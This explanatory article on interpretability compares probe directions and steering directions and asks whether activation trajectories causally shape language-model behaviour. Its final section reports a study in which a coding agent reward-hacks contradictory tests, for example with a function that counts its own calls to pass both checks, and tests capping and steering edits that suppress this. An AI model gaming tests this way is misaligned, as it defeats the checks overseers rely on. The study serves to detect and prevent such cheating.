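# When observed activation dynamics fail to be the causal handle on behaviour

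## What an activation trajectory is and what would make it a cause

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. An activation trajectory is the path these activations trace as the text grows. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of such networks, have found that features of this path often predict what a model will do. For example, a measurement of the activations may rise before a coding agent cheats on its tests, or two runs on the same question may diverge at the first word, with one ending in a correct answer and the other in an invented one.

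Changing the path sometimes changes the behaviour. In other cases, a simple edit to the activations that ignores the shape of the path works better or is the only edit that works. Few experiments compare the two kinds of edit directly.

### How the text and the trajectory grow together

A model turns each token of its prompt into a vector and passes that vector up through its layers. The running vector for each token is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write a layer's two additions for token t in roughly this way:

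h′_t = h_t + Attn(h_1, …, h_t)

h_t at the next layer = h′_t + MLP(h′_t)

Attn is attention, which collects information from the current token and all earlier ones. MLP is a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the new position.

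Earlier activations don't change as the model generates text, because no token's activation depends on the tokens after it. Programs can therefore store what attention needs from each past token, its "keys" and "values", in a KV cache. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes generation as a repeated update of that cache, in which the current cache and the newly sampled token determine the next cache, and only the sampling is random. On this description, the state of the system is the whole cache, which covers every layer and every past token. Researchers usually plot the activation at one layer for one token, which is a small part of that state.

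What the slice holds is partly a matter of hypothesis. Much of this research assumes that an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each with its own coefficient, plus a remainder. To follow one concept through a text, a researcher picks a direction v of length one and computes the projection

p_t = v·h_t

at each token t. With only two dimensions, v = (0.6, 0.8) and h_t = (1, 2) give p_t = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same, and plotting p_t against t gives the trajectory.

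Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, plotted curves of this kind over whole conversations, with one averaged point per turn. Their direction ran from the models' average activation when playing various characters to their average activation in the default assistant role. Across 100 simulated conversations per topic, the projection stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

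Such a curve has a level, meaning its value at some point, and dynamics, meaning the features that depend on time (slope, order, volatility, peaks, the moment at which two runs diverge). Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the curve's level but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous turn. Because the level depended mostly on what the user had just written, a line that looks like steady drift may be a series of separate responses to successive messages (though the messages themselves depend on the conversation so far). In other cases the dynamics are more informative. In coding agents, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that the maximum projection within a window of tokens gave more warning of a cheating edit than the mean did.

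### Probing, steering and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The most common form computes ŷ = σ(w·h), where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a probability. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of probing with the sentence "The cats run across the yard". A probe may detect from the subject's activation that it is plural, but the model may still choose "run" over "runs" on some other basis.

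Steering changes the activation while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The usual recipe starts from a difference in means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation in examples that show the behaviour minus the average in examples that do not. The edit is then

h_t ← h_t + αv

with α setting the strength. If v has length one, the projection rises by exactly α. Adding the same vector at every token therefore lifts the whole curve at that layer by the same amount and leaves its slope alone, at least until the altered text starts to feed back. The best w for a probe and the best v for steering need not be the same direction, since telling two classes apart is a different job from moving a model between them.

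Two variants will matter. To force the projection onto any chosen course q_t, one sets h_t ← h_t + (q_t − p_t)v, which replaces p_t by q_t and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. Activation capping acts only above a threshold τ:

h_t ← h_t − v·max(p_t − τ, 0)

A cap of τ = 0.7 lowers a projection of 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves a projection of 0.5 unchanged. Lu and colleagues instead used a floor, which raises the projection when it falls too far from the assistant end.

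Activation patching does away with the choice of direction and copies in an activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and one position overwritten:

h(Colosseum run) ← h(Eiffel run)

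If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference in this context; if the output doesn't change, the relevant information lay elsewhere. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for a "clean" and a "corrupted" run, and tests whether the patch restores the correct answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses a much larger patch, transplanting the full residual stream from one run into another at selected layers.

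### What an edit has to change

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate two questions that statisticians distinguish. The first is whether the activation h is informative about the behaviour y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A probe answers this question. The second is whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), where "do" means setting the activation to h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. An activation can be informative about refusal without affecting it, because something in an earlier layer may produce both.

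Neuroscience has an older version of the dispute, about whether the brain's electrical waves do anything or merely accompany the firing of neurons. Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, call a signal epiphenomenal to an outcome, given a set of predictors, if forcing the signal to other values leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged once the predictors are known. The definition carries over to trajectories with hardly any adjustment. Force the curve onto another course, leave everything else alone, and see whether the behaviour moves. (Real edits seldom leave everything else alone, which limits what any single result can establish.)

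*Causal models for dynamical systems* (Peters, Bauer and Pfister, 2020) defines an intervention on a changing quantity x as replacing its starting value, do(x_0 := ξ), or its rule of change, do(dx/dt := g). *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simulated tumour. Cutting the tumour's volume by 60% at one moment delays its growth, but it then regrows along the same curve and ends at the same size. To keep it smaller permanently, a treatment has to change the growth rate or some other parameter of the rule.

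In a language model, the weights fix the rule, and steering and patching leave the weights unchanged. State edits and dynamics edits therefore both act on activations, but they have different targets. A state edit sets or shifts an activation without regard to how it has been changing. The standard case is a constant steering vector, even when it is added at every token. A dynamics edit targets the course of the trajectory, for example by halving each step's rise or delaying a peak. Capping is a borderline case because its formula uses only the current value, but it belongs with the dynamics edits because it trims the peaks and leaves ordinary tokens alone.

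### Two routes from one token to the next

Editing the activation at layer 20 for the twelfth token of a response can affect the fiftieth token by two routes. First, attention at later positions uses keys and values computed from the edited activation. Second, the edit may change which token the program draws next, so that every layer at every later position processes a different text. Khorasani and colleagues write the second route as a chain from hidden state to scores to token to next hidden state, with the cache of past attention states carried alongside. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a steering edit as spreading vertically, up through the remaining layers, and horizontally, into future tokens.

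In the layer equations above, attention takes in the output of the layer below, so the edit at layer 20 directly affects later tokens only at layer 21 and above. If the sampled text stays the same, the layer-20 curve returns at the thirteenth token to exactly where it would have been without the edit. Activations at a single layer can therefore affect that layer's later activations only through the text.

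To isolate the attention route, an experimenter can hold the text fixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a response by Anthropic's Claude models, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted word, the model replied that the word was intended. The inserted word was the same both times, so the difference in the reply had to start from the altered activations. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. In small models that reason in vectors without writing words, *SCIT* (2026) found that replacing the cache transferred far more of a counterfactual answer than replacing the current hidden state alone. In those models, the information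 stored from past positions mattered more than the latest point on the trajectory.

Evidence for the text route is easy to find but harder to interpret. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that phrases about recalling something coincide with shifts in a model's representations before the recalled details appear, which suggests that the phrases help cause the shifts. Zhu and Zhu steered a model only at the last token of a harmful prompt. It produced "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. The word "Sorry" may have sustained the refusal, or later tokens may have kept attending to the edited activation. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their behavioural experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

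### A ramp that does nothing

Two small invented models show what can follow from this. In the first, the prompt fixes a hidden choice Z, which alone determines whether the model performs some act. Z is 1 if the model will perform it and 0 if it won't. The projection is p_t = 0.1·t·Z, so when Z is 1 the curve climbs from 0.1 at the first step to 1.0 at the tenth, and when Z is 0 it stays at zero.

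Here the slope predicts the act perfectly, and so does the level at any step. Clamping p_t to zero throughout removes the ramp, but a model with Z = 1 still performs the act. Changing Z from 1 to 0 removes both the act and the ramp. By Jalaldoust and Zabeh's definition, the curve is epiphenomenal.

Adding measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the example more deceptive. At step 1 the two groups are half a standard deviation apart, and a probe on p_t has an AUROC of about 0.64. By step 10 they are five standard deviations apart, and the AUROC exceeds 0.999. A plot of the probe's AUROC would look like a decision forming over ten steps, even though the prompt had determined the decision before step 1.

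Real models sometimes look like this. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models call an external tool, such as a search function, or answer without one. Probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models and both benchmarks. The probes' accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by its end. Steering along the pre-reasoning direction flipped between 7 and 79% of choices, depending on model and benchmark, while steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar pattern for final answers, which could be predicted before any reasoning with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks.

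The match with the toy model is loose, though. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from activations before generation, but added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. This changed the counterpart of Z and everything downstream of it together. Showing that the path has no causal effect would require editing the early state alone and, separately, clamping the later path.

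In other models, the decision seems to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes on a model that reasons about whether to intervene or abstain. For most of the reasoning, the probes decoded the decision hardly better than was possible from the text alone. Their performance then jumped, reaching an AUROC of 0.976 after the reasoning ended. With reasoning switched off, they reached 0.997 from the start. The sudden jump and the contrast with the no-reasoning mode make it more likely that the decision formed late. A rising curve alone would be weak evidence for this, as the noisy toy model shows.

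### A ramp that does the work

In the second toy model, p starts at 0 and each step adds 0.1 to the previous value. The act occurs if p exceeds 0.5 at step 10. Without an edit, p reaches 1.0 and the act occurs. A dynamics edit that cuts the increase to 0.04 per step prevents the act, because p is only 0.4 at step 10. A state edit that subtracts 0.6 once, for example at step 3, also leaves p at 0.4 at step 10 and prevents the act.

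| Value of p at | Unedited | Slope cut to 0.04 | 0.6 subtracted at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| Step 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Step 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Step 12 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

A successful state edit does not show that the dynamics are irrelevant, because the edit may work through them. The subtraction set the ramp back by six steps, much as the simulated surgery set back the tumour, and it worked because the ramp was too slow to recover by step 10. If the slope is doubled to 0.2, the same subtraction leaves p at 1.4 and the act goes ahead. If the deadline is instead moved to step 12, the slope cut still prevents the act but the subtraction does not.

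Even in this model, the slope matters only through the level it produces. A curve that stayed at zero until step 9 and then jumped to 1.0 would also trigger the act. Showing that the shape of a path itself matters would require stronger evidence, such as two paths that end at the same point but lead to different behaviour. The model also assumes that p carries over from one step to the next, whereas the value at a single layer of a language model carries over only through the text.

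Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found something close to the second toy model in practice. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 worked examples of answers in an undesirable persona, a psychopathic one for instance, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same vein. They also steered it towards or away from the persona. One formula fitted the log odds of a persona-matching answer:

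log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m the steering strength. The constant b reflects the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α (no longer the steering strength) govern how fast the examples add up. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N_cross = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, γ = 0.1 and b = −0.5, this is the toy ramp and its threshold. Without steering, the crossing comes at N = 5. Steering with a·m = −0.6 moves it to N = 11, and cutting γ to 0.04 instead moves it to N = 12.5. In the experiments, predicted and observed crossing points correlated at 0.97.

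The formula describes average behaviour over examples in the prompt, not a projection that climbs while the model writes. Bigelow and colleagues estimated γ from the data without trying to change it, and they ran the state edit but not the slope edit. Their steering still changed how many examples it took for the persona to take over, so it worked through the accumulation, which it left in place.

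## Why the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not control it

Researchers often project activations onto the direction that best separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it, because this gives clean curves on a plot. But a direction can separate the two classes well by cancelling noise, and pushing activations along it may do little to change whether the model shows the behaviour. An edit to the plotted curve can therefore fail because of the chosen direction, whether or not the dynamics affect the behaviour.

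### Two directions from the same data

Δμ is the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋, and we assume that activations scatter around both means with the same covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the dimensions, and the other entries measure how pairs of dimensions vary together.

Along a direction w, the two averages lie w·Δμ apart, and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. A good classifier needs a gap that is large relative to the spread, so w should maximise

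J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, and therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same Σ, no other score has a higher AUROC. When the dimensions vary independently, the formula divides each dimension's shift by its variance. If two dimensions both shift by 1, one with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, and one with a variance of 100 gets a weight of 0.01. The mean difference ignores variance, so it gives both dimensions a weight of 1.

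The two directions can also differ when noise is shared between dimensions. Let y be 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent, and let an activation have two dimensions:

h₁ = 2y + n + e

h₂ = n

Here n is noise with a variance of 4 that affects both dimensions, such as the topic of the text, and e is separate noise with a variance of 1. The behaviour shifts only h₁, so Δμ = (2, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), which gives Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2, −2), or (1, −1) after rescaling. The classifier puts half of its weight on h₂, which the behaviour does not shift, because subtracting h₂ from h₁ cancels n and leaves 2y + e. Its AUROC is 0.92, compared with 0.74 along the mean difference.

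Adding the classifier's direction, (1, −1), to an activation with y = 0 raises the classifier's score by 2, the full gap between the classes, so a probe would classify the behaviour as present. But this edit moves h₁ only half as far as the behaviour would, and it also changes h₂, which the behaviour does not affect. Adding (2, 0) instead produces exactly the activation that y = 1 would have given with the same noise.

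Flattening a curve has the same problem. Adding (−1, 1) is the smallest edit along the classifier's direction that lowers the score of an activation with y = 1 by 2. The plot then looks as if the behaviour has gone, but half of the shift in h₁ remains.

How much this matters depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If they use h₁ alone, a push of length one along the classifier's direction has 71% of the effect of an equal push along the mean difference. If they compute h₁ − h₂, cancelling the noise as the classifier does, the push along the classifier's direction has 141% of the effect. We can use the algebra to explain why the two directions differ, but we need experiments to find out which one steers better.

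### Comparing directions at equal disturbance

A stronger push changes more of everything, including text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compared directions at a fixed level of disturbance, which they measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on truthfulness and on the sentiment of reviews. Their directions formed a continuous family:

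w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix. The correction for noise is nearly complete when λ is small, but the direction returns to the mean difference when λ is much larger than the variances in Σ. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best predicted the concept was near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The mean difference was a mediocre probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, so a plot of activations along a good steering direction can show only weak separation. For truthfulness, pushing along the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as pushing along the mean difference.

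Most of this follows from the angle between the directions. Sadeghi and Becker supposed that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The relative effect is then

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (relative strength of the push) × cos(angle between w_λ and Δμ)

At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the disturbance budget. For truthfulness in Qwen at λ = τ, the formula predicted 33% of the mean difference's effect, and the measured value was 25%. Across the family, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in every case. In terms of the toy example, these models behaved more as if their later layers used h₁ than h₁ − h₂.

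For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56%, but the probe used long review excerpts while the steering prompts used short ones. With matching texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The gap between the best reading direction and the best steering direction remained under this control in all six cases. One unexpected result was that, for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ now steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost most of its effect.

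### Instruction conflicts

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied what a model does when its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, contradicts the user. The system prompt might demand JSON, for example, while the user demands plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually sides with the user. For the steering tests they used four such conflicts, and counted how often the model followed the system prompt among its coherent responses. (The restriction to coherent responses was necessary. One setting scored 0.276 on the raw count while 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.)

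| Direction added at layer 12 | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| Covariance-adjusted mean difference, all conflicts pooled | 0.156 |
| Average of four probes, one per conflict | 0.530 |

The covariance-adjusted direction separated the two outcomes best and hardly steered at all. It also caused refusals and repetition.

These results don't show that the mean difference steers better than probes, because the best-performing direction is itself an average of logistic-regression probes, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues report no steering result for the plain mean difference. At a strength where this average scored 0.395, the individual probes scored between 0.11 and 0.26. A plausible explanation is that each probe mixes a signal about who wins with details of its own conflict, and averaging keeps what the four probes have in common. Pooling the data before training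 doesn't have the same effect, because the conflicts with the largest shifts dominate the result. On the full benchmark of 41 conflicts, a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style, without activations, predicted the winner with 80% accuracy. A probe trained on pooled data can therefore gain much of its accuracy by identifying the conflict.

In the same experiments, Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a small test of whether the shape of the curve matters. Besides adding a constant vector, they tried setting the projection to a fixed target as the model generated, which removes its variation from token to token. At matched strength, the share following the system prompt peaked at 0.530 with the constant vector and 0.522 with the fixed target, so that variation seems to have contributed almost nothing. The comparison is unusually direct, though it covers only one direction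 at one layer of one model.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers also use probe accuracy to decide where to intervene. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in three models that accept text, speech and images. At each layer, they measured how well a probe could recognise emotions. They also added an emotion direction, based on a difference in means, to the model's activations and used a separate classifier to score the emotion in its output.

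In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, reading emotion from the activations worked best at layer 27, the last of 28 (numbered from 0), while steering worked best at layer 18 or 20, depending on the steering strength. At layer 27, steering towards joy raised the classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. At layer 18, it raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much, though with only 30 prompts the confidence interval narrowly included zero. Wang and colleagues report a ratio of 26, but it compares layer 27 alone with simultaneous edits at four layers.

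Depth partly explains why a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. By the last layer, the activations contain the information a probe needs, but no further layers remain to act on an edit. This explanation fits Phi-4-Multimodal, where reading worked best at layer 25 and steering at layer 15, but not MiniCPM-o-4.5, where reading peaked at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. Multiplying readability by the number of remaining layers predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen and within one layer in Phi-4, but missed it by nine layers in MiniCPM. MiniCPM's steering peak may not mean much, since steering the model towards joy at four layers at once had no measurable effect.

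Probe accuracy still partly predicted where steering worked. Across Qwen's layers, probe accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.36 or 0.45, depending on steering strength, and the correlations in the other models were 0.55 and 0.36. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers as a dissociation, and the results met only the gap criterion. This evidence supports the claim that the most readable layer is a poor choice for steering, but it does not show that readability and steerability are unrelated.

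### Choosing components by their effect

The mismatch is larger among attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models represent whether a prompt concerns the near or the distant future ("this afternoon" or "in fifty years"). They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could predict the time horizon from each head's output, and again by how much the model's output changed when they patched or removed the head. The two kinds of ranking correlated at only 0.04 to 0.31 and shared almost none of their top ten heads.

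One reason may be that almost every head carried the information. The median probe accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.98, so the ranking depended on small differences between heads that were all easy to decode. Information available throughout the residual stream will show up in many heads that don't use it.

Gupta and Shenk also patched only the projection onto the mean difference, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. This had a measurable effect in six models but practically none in Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing the whole residual stream worked normally. They could not tell whether Llama uses some other direction or their run had a technical fault. If the result is real, the mean difference can also be the wrong direction to intervene on.

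Generative causal mediation, a method from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, drops probe accuracy and selects heads by their measured effect. To find heads that control whether a model writes verse, an experimenter collects one response to a prompt that asks for prose and another to the same prompt asking for verse. The experimenter then runs the prose prompt again, replaces one head's output with its output from the verse run, and computes

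IE = log π(verse response | prose prompt, patched head) − log π(prose response | prose prompt, patched head)

where π is the probability of the entire response. A high score means that this one head makes the whole verse response more likely relative to the prose response. Repeating the procedure for every head gives a ranking, and steering then acts on the top few per cent. Because the score covers every token of a long response, it suits behaviours such as style or flattery that no single word reveals.

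Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared the methods on three models and three tasks: inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and producing verse. Steering succeeded in 40% of cases on average with heads chosen this way, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. The advantage over probes depended on the edit. With mean-difference vectors, success across the nine model-task pairs averaged 51% for the first group and 37% for the probe-chosen heads. When the edit overwrote each head with an average activation, the averages were 39% and 37%, and the probe-chosen heads did clearly better in some cases. For verse in Qwen, that kind of edit succeeded 45% of the time with probe-chosen heads and 20% with the first group.

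A causal measurement also has to match the intended edit. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of setting each head's output to zero, but steering the heads selected this way succeeded in only 26% of cases, no better than random. Zeroing a head shows whether the model depends on it, while steering requires heads that can push the output towards the new behaviour, and those may be different heads.

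### When separation goes with control

A direction that predicts a behaviour well can also control it, as output language clearly shows. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used principal component analysis to find the 150 directions along which activations vary most, then picked the one with the largest gap between two languages relative to the spread within each. Pushing along it at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B turned English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters, against 2.7% for a random push of the same size. It also beat a push of matched size along the difference between the two languages' mean activations, with success rates of 24.5% against 11.2% into Chinese and 47.5% against 25.2% into English. Steering along such directions worked in seven models from four families.

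Srivastav chose the direction for how well it separates the two languages, but only from among high-variance directions. That excludes the low-variance dimensions that the Fisher discriminant weights heavily. In a sample that mixes two languages, the difference between them is probably also a large source of variance, so a direction that predicts the language can lie close to one that changes it.

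Sadeghi and Becker found a milder case when they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. Where the model's original answer was wrong and uncertain, steering along the best probe direction increased such replies by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while steering along the mean difference increased them by 30 and 18. The mean difference had a clearly larger effect only in Llama, at 44 points against 32.

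Sometimes none of the directions tested controls the behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct more often in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. The methods included probe weights and the mean difference, and none consistently helped on held-out questions. One trained adapter raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, but the failure is understandable, because an activation may indicate that an answer is likely to be right without containing what is needed to correct a wrong one.

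Even a steering vector that works on average can fail on particular prompts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts by their activations. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation projected negatively onto the steering direction. The paper interprets this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt, so the vector has nothing to amplify.

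Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built a mean-difference vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat to find what distinguishes steerable behaviours from the rest. The effects varied between prompts, and on some prompts steering shifted the behaviour in the wrong direction. Steering was stronger and reversed less often for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated clearly along the mean difference. It was also more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way.

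Better separation predicted better control across behaviours in Braun's data, whereas choosing the most separable direction harmed control in the truthfulness and instruction-conflict experiments. These findings are compatible because Braun computed the direction the same way for every behaviour, so better separation meant a more consistent shift between the classes. Adjusting the direction for a single behaviour can improve separation by cancelling noise, as moving from (1, 0) to (1, −1) did in the toy example, without changing the shift between the classes.

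## Reward hacking in coding agents: spikes that warn and constant shifts that work

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many turns) can do this by rigging its program to pass the tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues studied how the projection of the model's activations onto one direction changed before such hacks, and chose an edit to match that pattern. They also tried a constant shift along the same direction. Both edits nearly eliminated the hacking.

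### Tasks with contradictory tests

The agent was Qwen3.5-27B, and its tasks came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that corrupts the tests of ordinary programming problems. In the variant that Meek and colleagues used, the test file keeps the original check and adds a copy with a different answer, so that f(2), for example, must equal 4 on one line and 5 on another. The agent may submit up to ten times. No correct program can pass both checks, so any pass is a hack, such as a program that counts its own calls and returns 4 the first time and 5 the second.

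Meek and colleagues started from 103 transcripts, one per task, of which 42 ended in a hack. The transcripts averaged about 80,000 tokens and ran to as many as 120 turns. A second model, GLM-5, labelled each segment of roughly one sentence. A segment was labelled "hack" if the agent was heading towards cheating, and "decline" if it rejected cheating or committed to submitting an honest solution that would fail. Measured against human labels, the hack labels had an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score.

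Of the 42 hacked transcripts, 24 were used to build the direction and 8 to choose the layer and thresholds. The 30-task test set combined the tasks from the other 10 transcripts with 20 tasks on which the agent had originally behaved honestly.

### The hack-versus-decline direction

Transcripts differ in subject matter, length and much else that has nothing to do with hacking. To cancel these differences, Meek and colleagues made the comparison inside each transcript: the average activation over its hack segments minus the average over the rest of its reasoning. Averaging these differences across transcripts gives v_h. The same procedure for decline segments gives v_d. With hats marking vectors rescaled to length one, the final direction is

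u = (v̂_h − v̂_d) / ‖v̂_h − v̂_d‖

A high projection onto u means that an activation looks more like hacking than like declining. The hack and decline vectors have a cosine of 0.35. If both have length one, (1 + 0.35)/2, or about two thirds, of each one's squared length lies along the direction they share, and subtracting one from the other removes that part. So most of what distinguishes a hack segment from ordinary reasoning also distinguishes a decline segment, probably because both come at a point of decision.

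Meek and colleagues used layer 35, where u best separated hack segments from decline segments. Wang and colleagues' results on emotion suggest that choosing a layer this way is risky. It worked here, perhaps because nearly half of the network came after the edit.

### Peaks before a hack

Meek and colleagues plotted the projection token by token and noticed that it became volatile shortly before the agent wrote about hacking or carried it out. They suspected that brief spikes would give more warning than a sustained rise, so they trained a classifier to predict whether the agent's next tool call (a command such as editing a file or submitting) would write hacking code. The classifier received either the mean or the maximum projection over the most recent reasoning tokens. It also received the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions, so that a long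 and frustrating transcript alone could not explain the result. The maximum was consistently more informative than the mean.

The maximum can rise because projections become more volatile or because a few tokens project strongly. If projections scatter independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 20 tokens averages 1.87. Doubling the standard deviation doubles this to 3.73 and leaves the mean at 0. If instead 18 tokens sit at 0 and two tokens, in a phrase about cheating, sit at 5, the maximum is 5 and the mean is only 0.5. Here the maximum is the better predictor because the mean dilutes the short, relevant phrase. Comparing the maximum with the mean doesn't distinguish these cases, and Meek and colleagues did not test the variance itself as a predictor.

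They then reasoned that if peaks best predict a hack, a natural intervention is to clip them.

### Capping against constant addition

Meek and colleagues applied two edits to the projection p_t at layer 35 throughout the agent's reasoning. Capping, which they took from Lu and colleagues, replaces p_t with min(p_t, τ), where τ is the threshold. Constant addition replaces it with p_t + s, and a negative s pushes away from hacking. They ran each setting 60 times, twice on each of the 30 impossible tasks. They also ran the agent on the original, solvable versions of the tasks to check whether steering had damaged its ability to program.

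| Setting | Hack rate, % (90% interval) | Honest submissions, % | Solve rate on original tasks, % (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 (18–37) | 60 | 75 (65–83) |
| Cap at 0 | 10 (5–18) | 67 | 75 (65–83) |
| Cap at −4 | 5 (2–12) | 78 | 77 (67–84) |
| Cap at −8 | 3 (1–10) | 72 | 77 (67–84) |
| Cap at −12 | 0 (0–4) | 75 | 72 (61–80) |
| Cap at −16 | 0 (0–4) | 85 | 73 (63–82) |
| Add −2 | 3 (1–10) | 80 | 72 (61–80) |
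| Add −4 | 2 (0–7) | 88 | 70 (60–79) |
| Add −6 | 0 (0–4) | 78 | 77 (67–84) |
| Add −8 | 0 (0–4) | 77 | 70 (60–79) |
| Add optimised vector at 16 | 0 (0–4) | 92 | 82 (72–88) |

The table supports the claim that both edits cut hacking sharply without a clear loss of programming ability. It doesn't establish that addition works better than capping. At the mildest settings, adding −2 left hacking in 3% of runs and capping at 0 left it in 10%, but that is two runs against six, a difference that chance could easily produce. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat two attempts at the same task as independent.

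Meek and colleagues found the optimised vector in the last row differently, by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model more likely to write sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" and less likely to write 108 sentences in which it had committed to a hack. The solve rate with this vector was 82%, which is four more solved runs than without steering. At strengths of 12 and 20, the same vector gave solve rates of 77% and 72%, so the apparent improvement in programming is probably noise.

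They trained another vector on the same examples, this time with the cap in place during training. With this vector, the hack rates were 3%, 2% and 0% at thresholds of −4, −8 and −12, and the solve rates were 70%, 63% and 65%. The vector trained for constant addition had eliminated hacking at all three strengths, with solve rates of 72% to 82%. So when each edit used a vector trained for it, the constant edit did slightly better, if anything.

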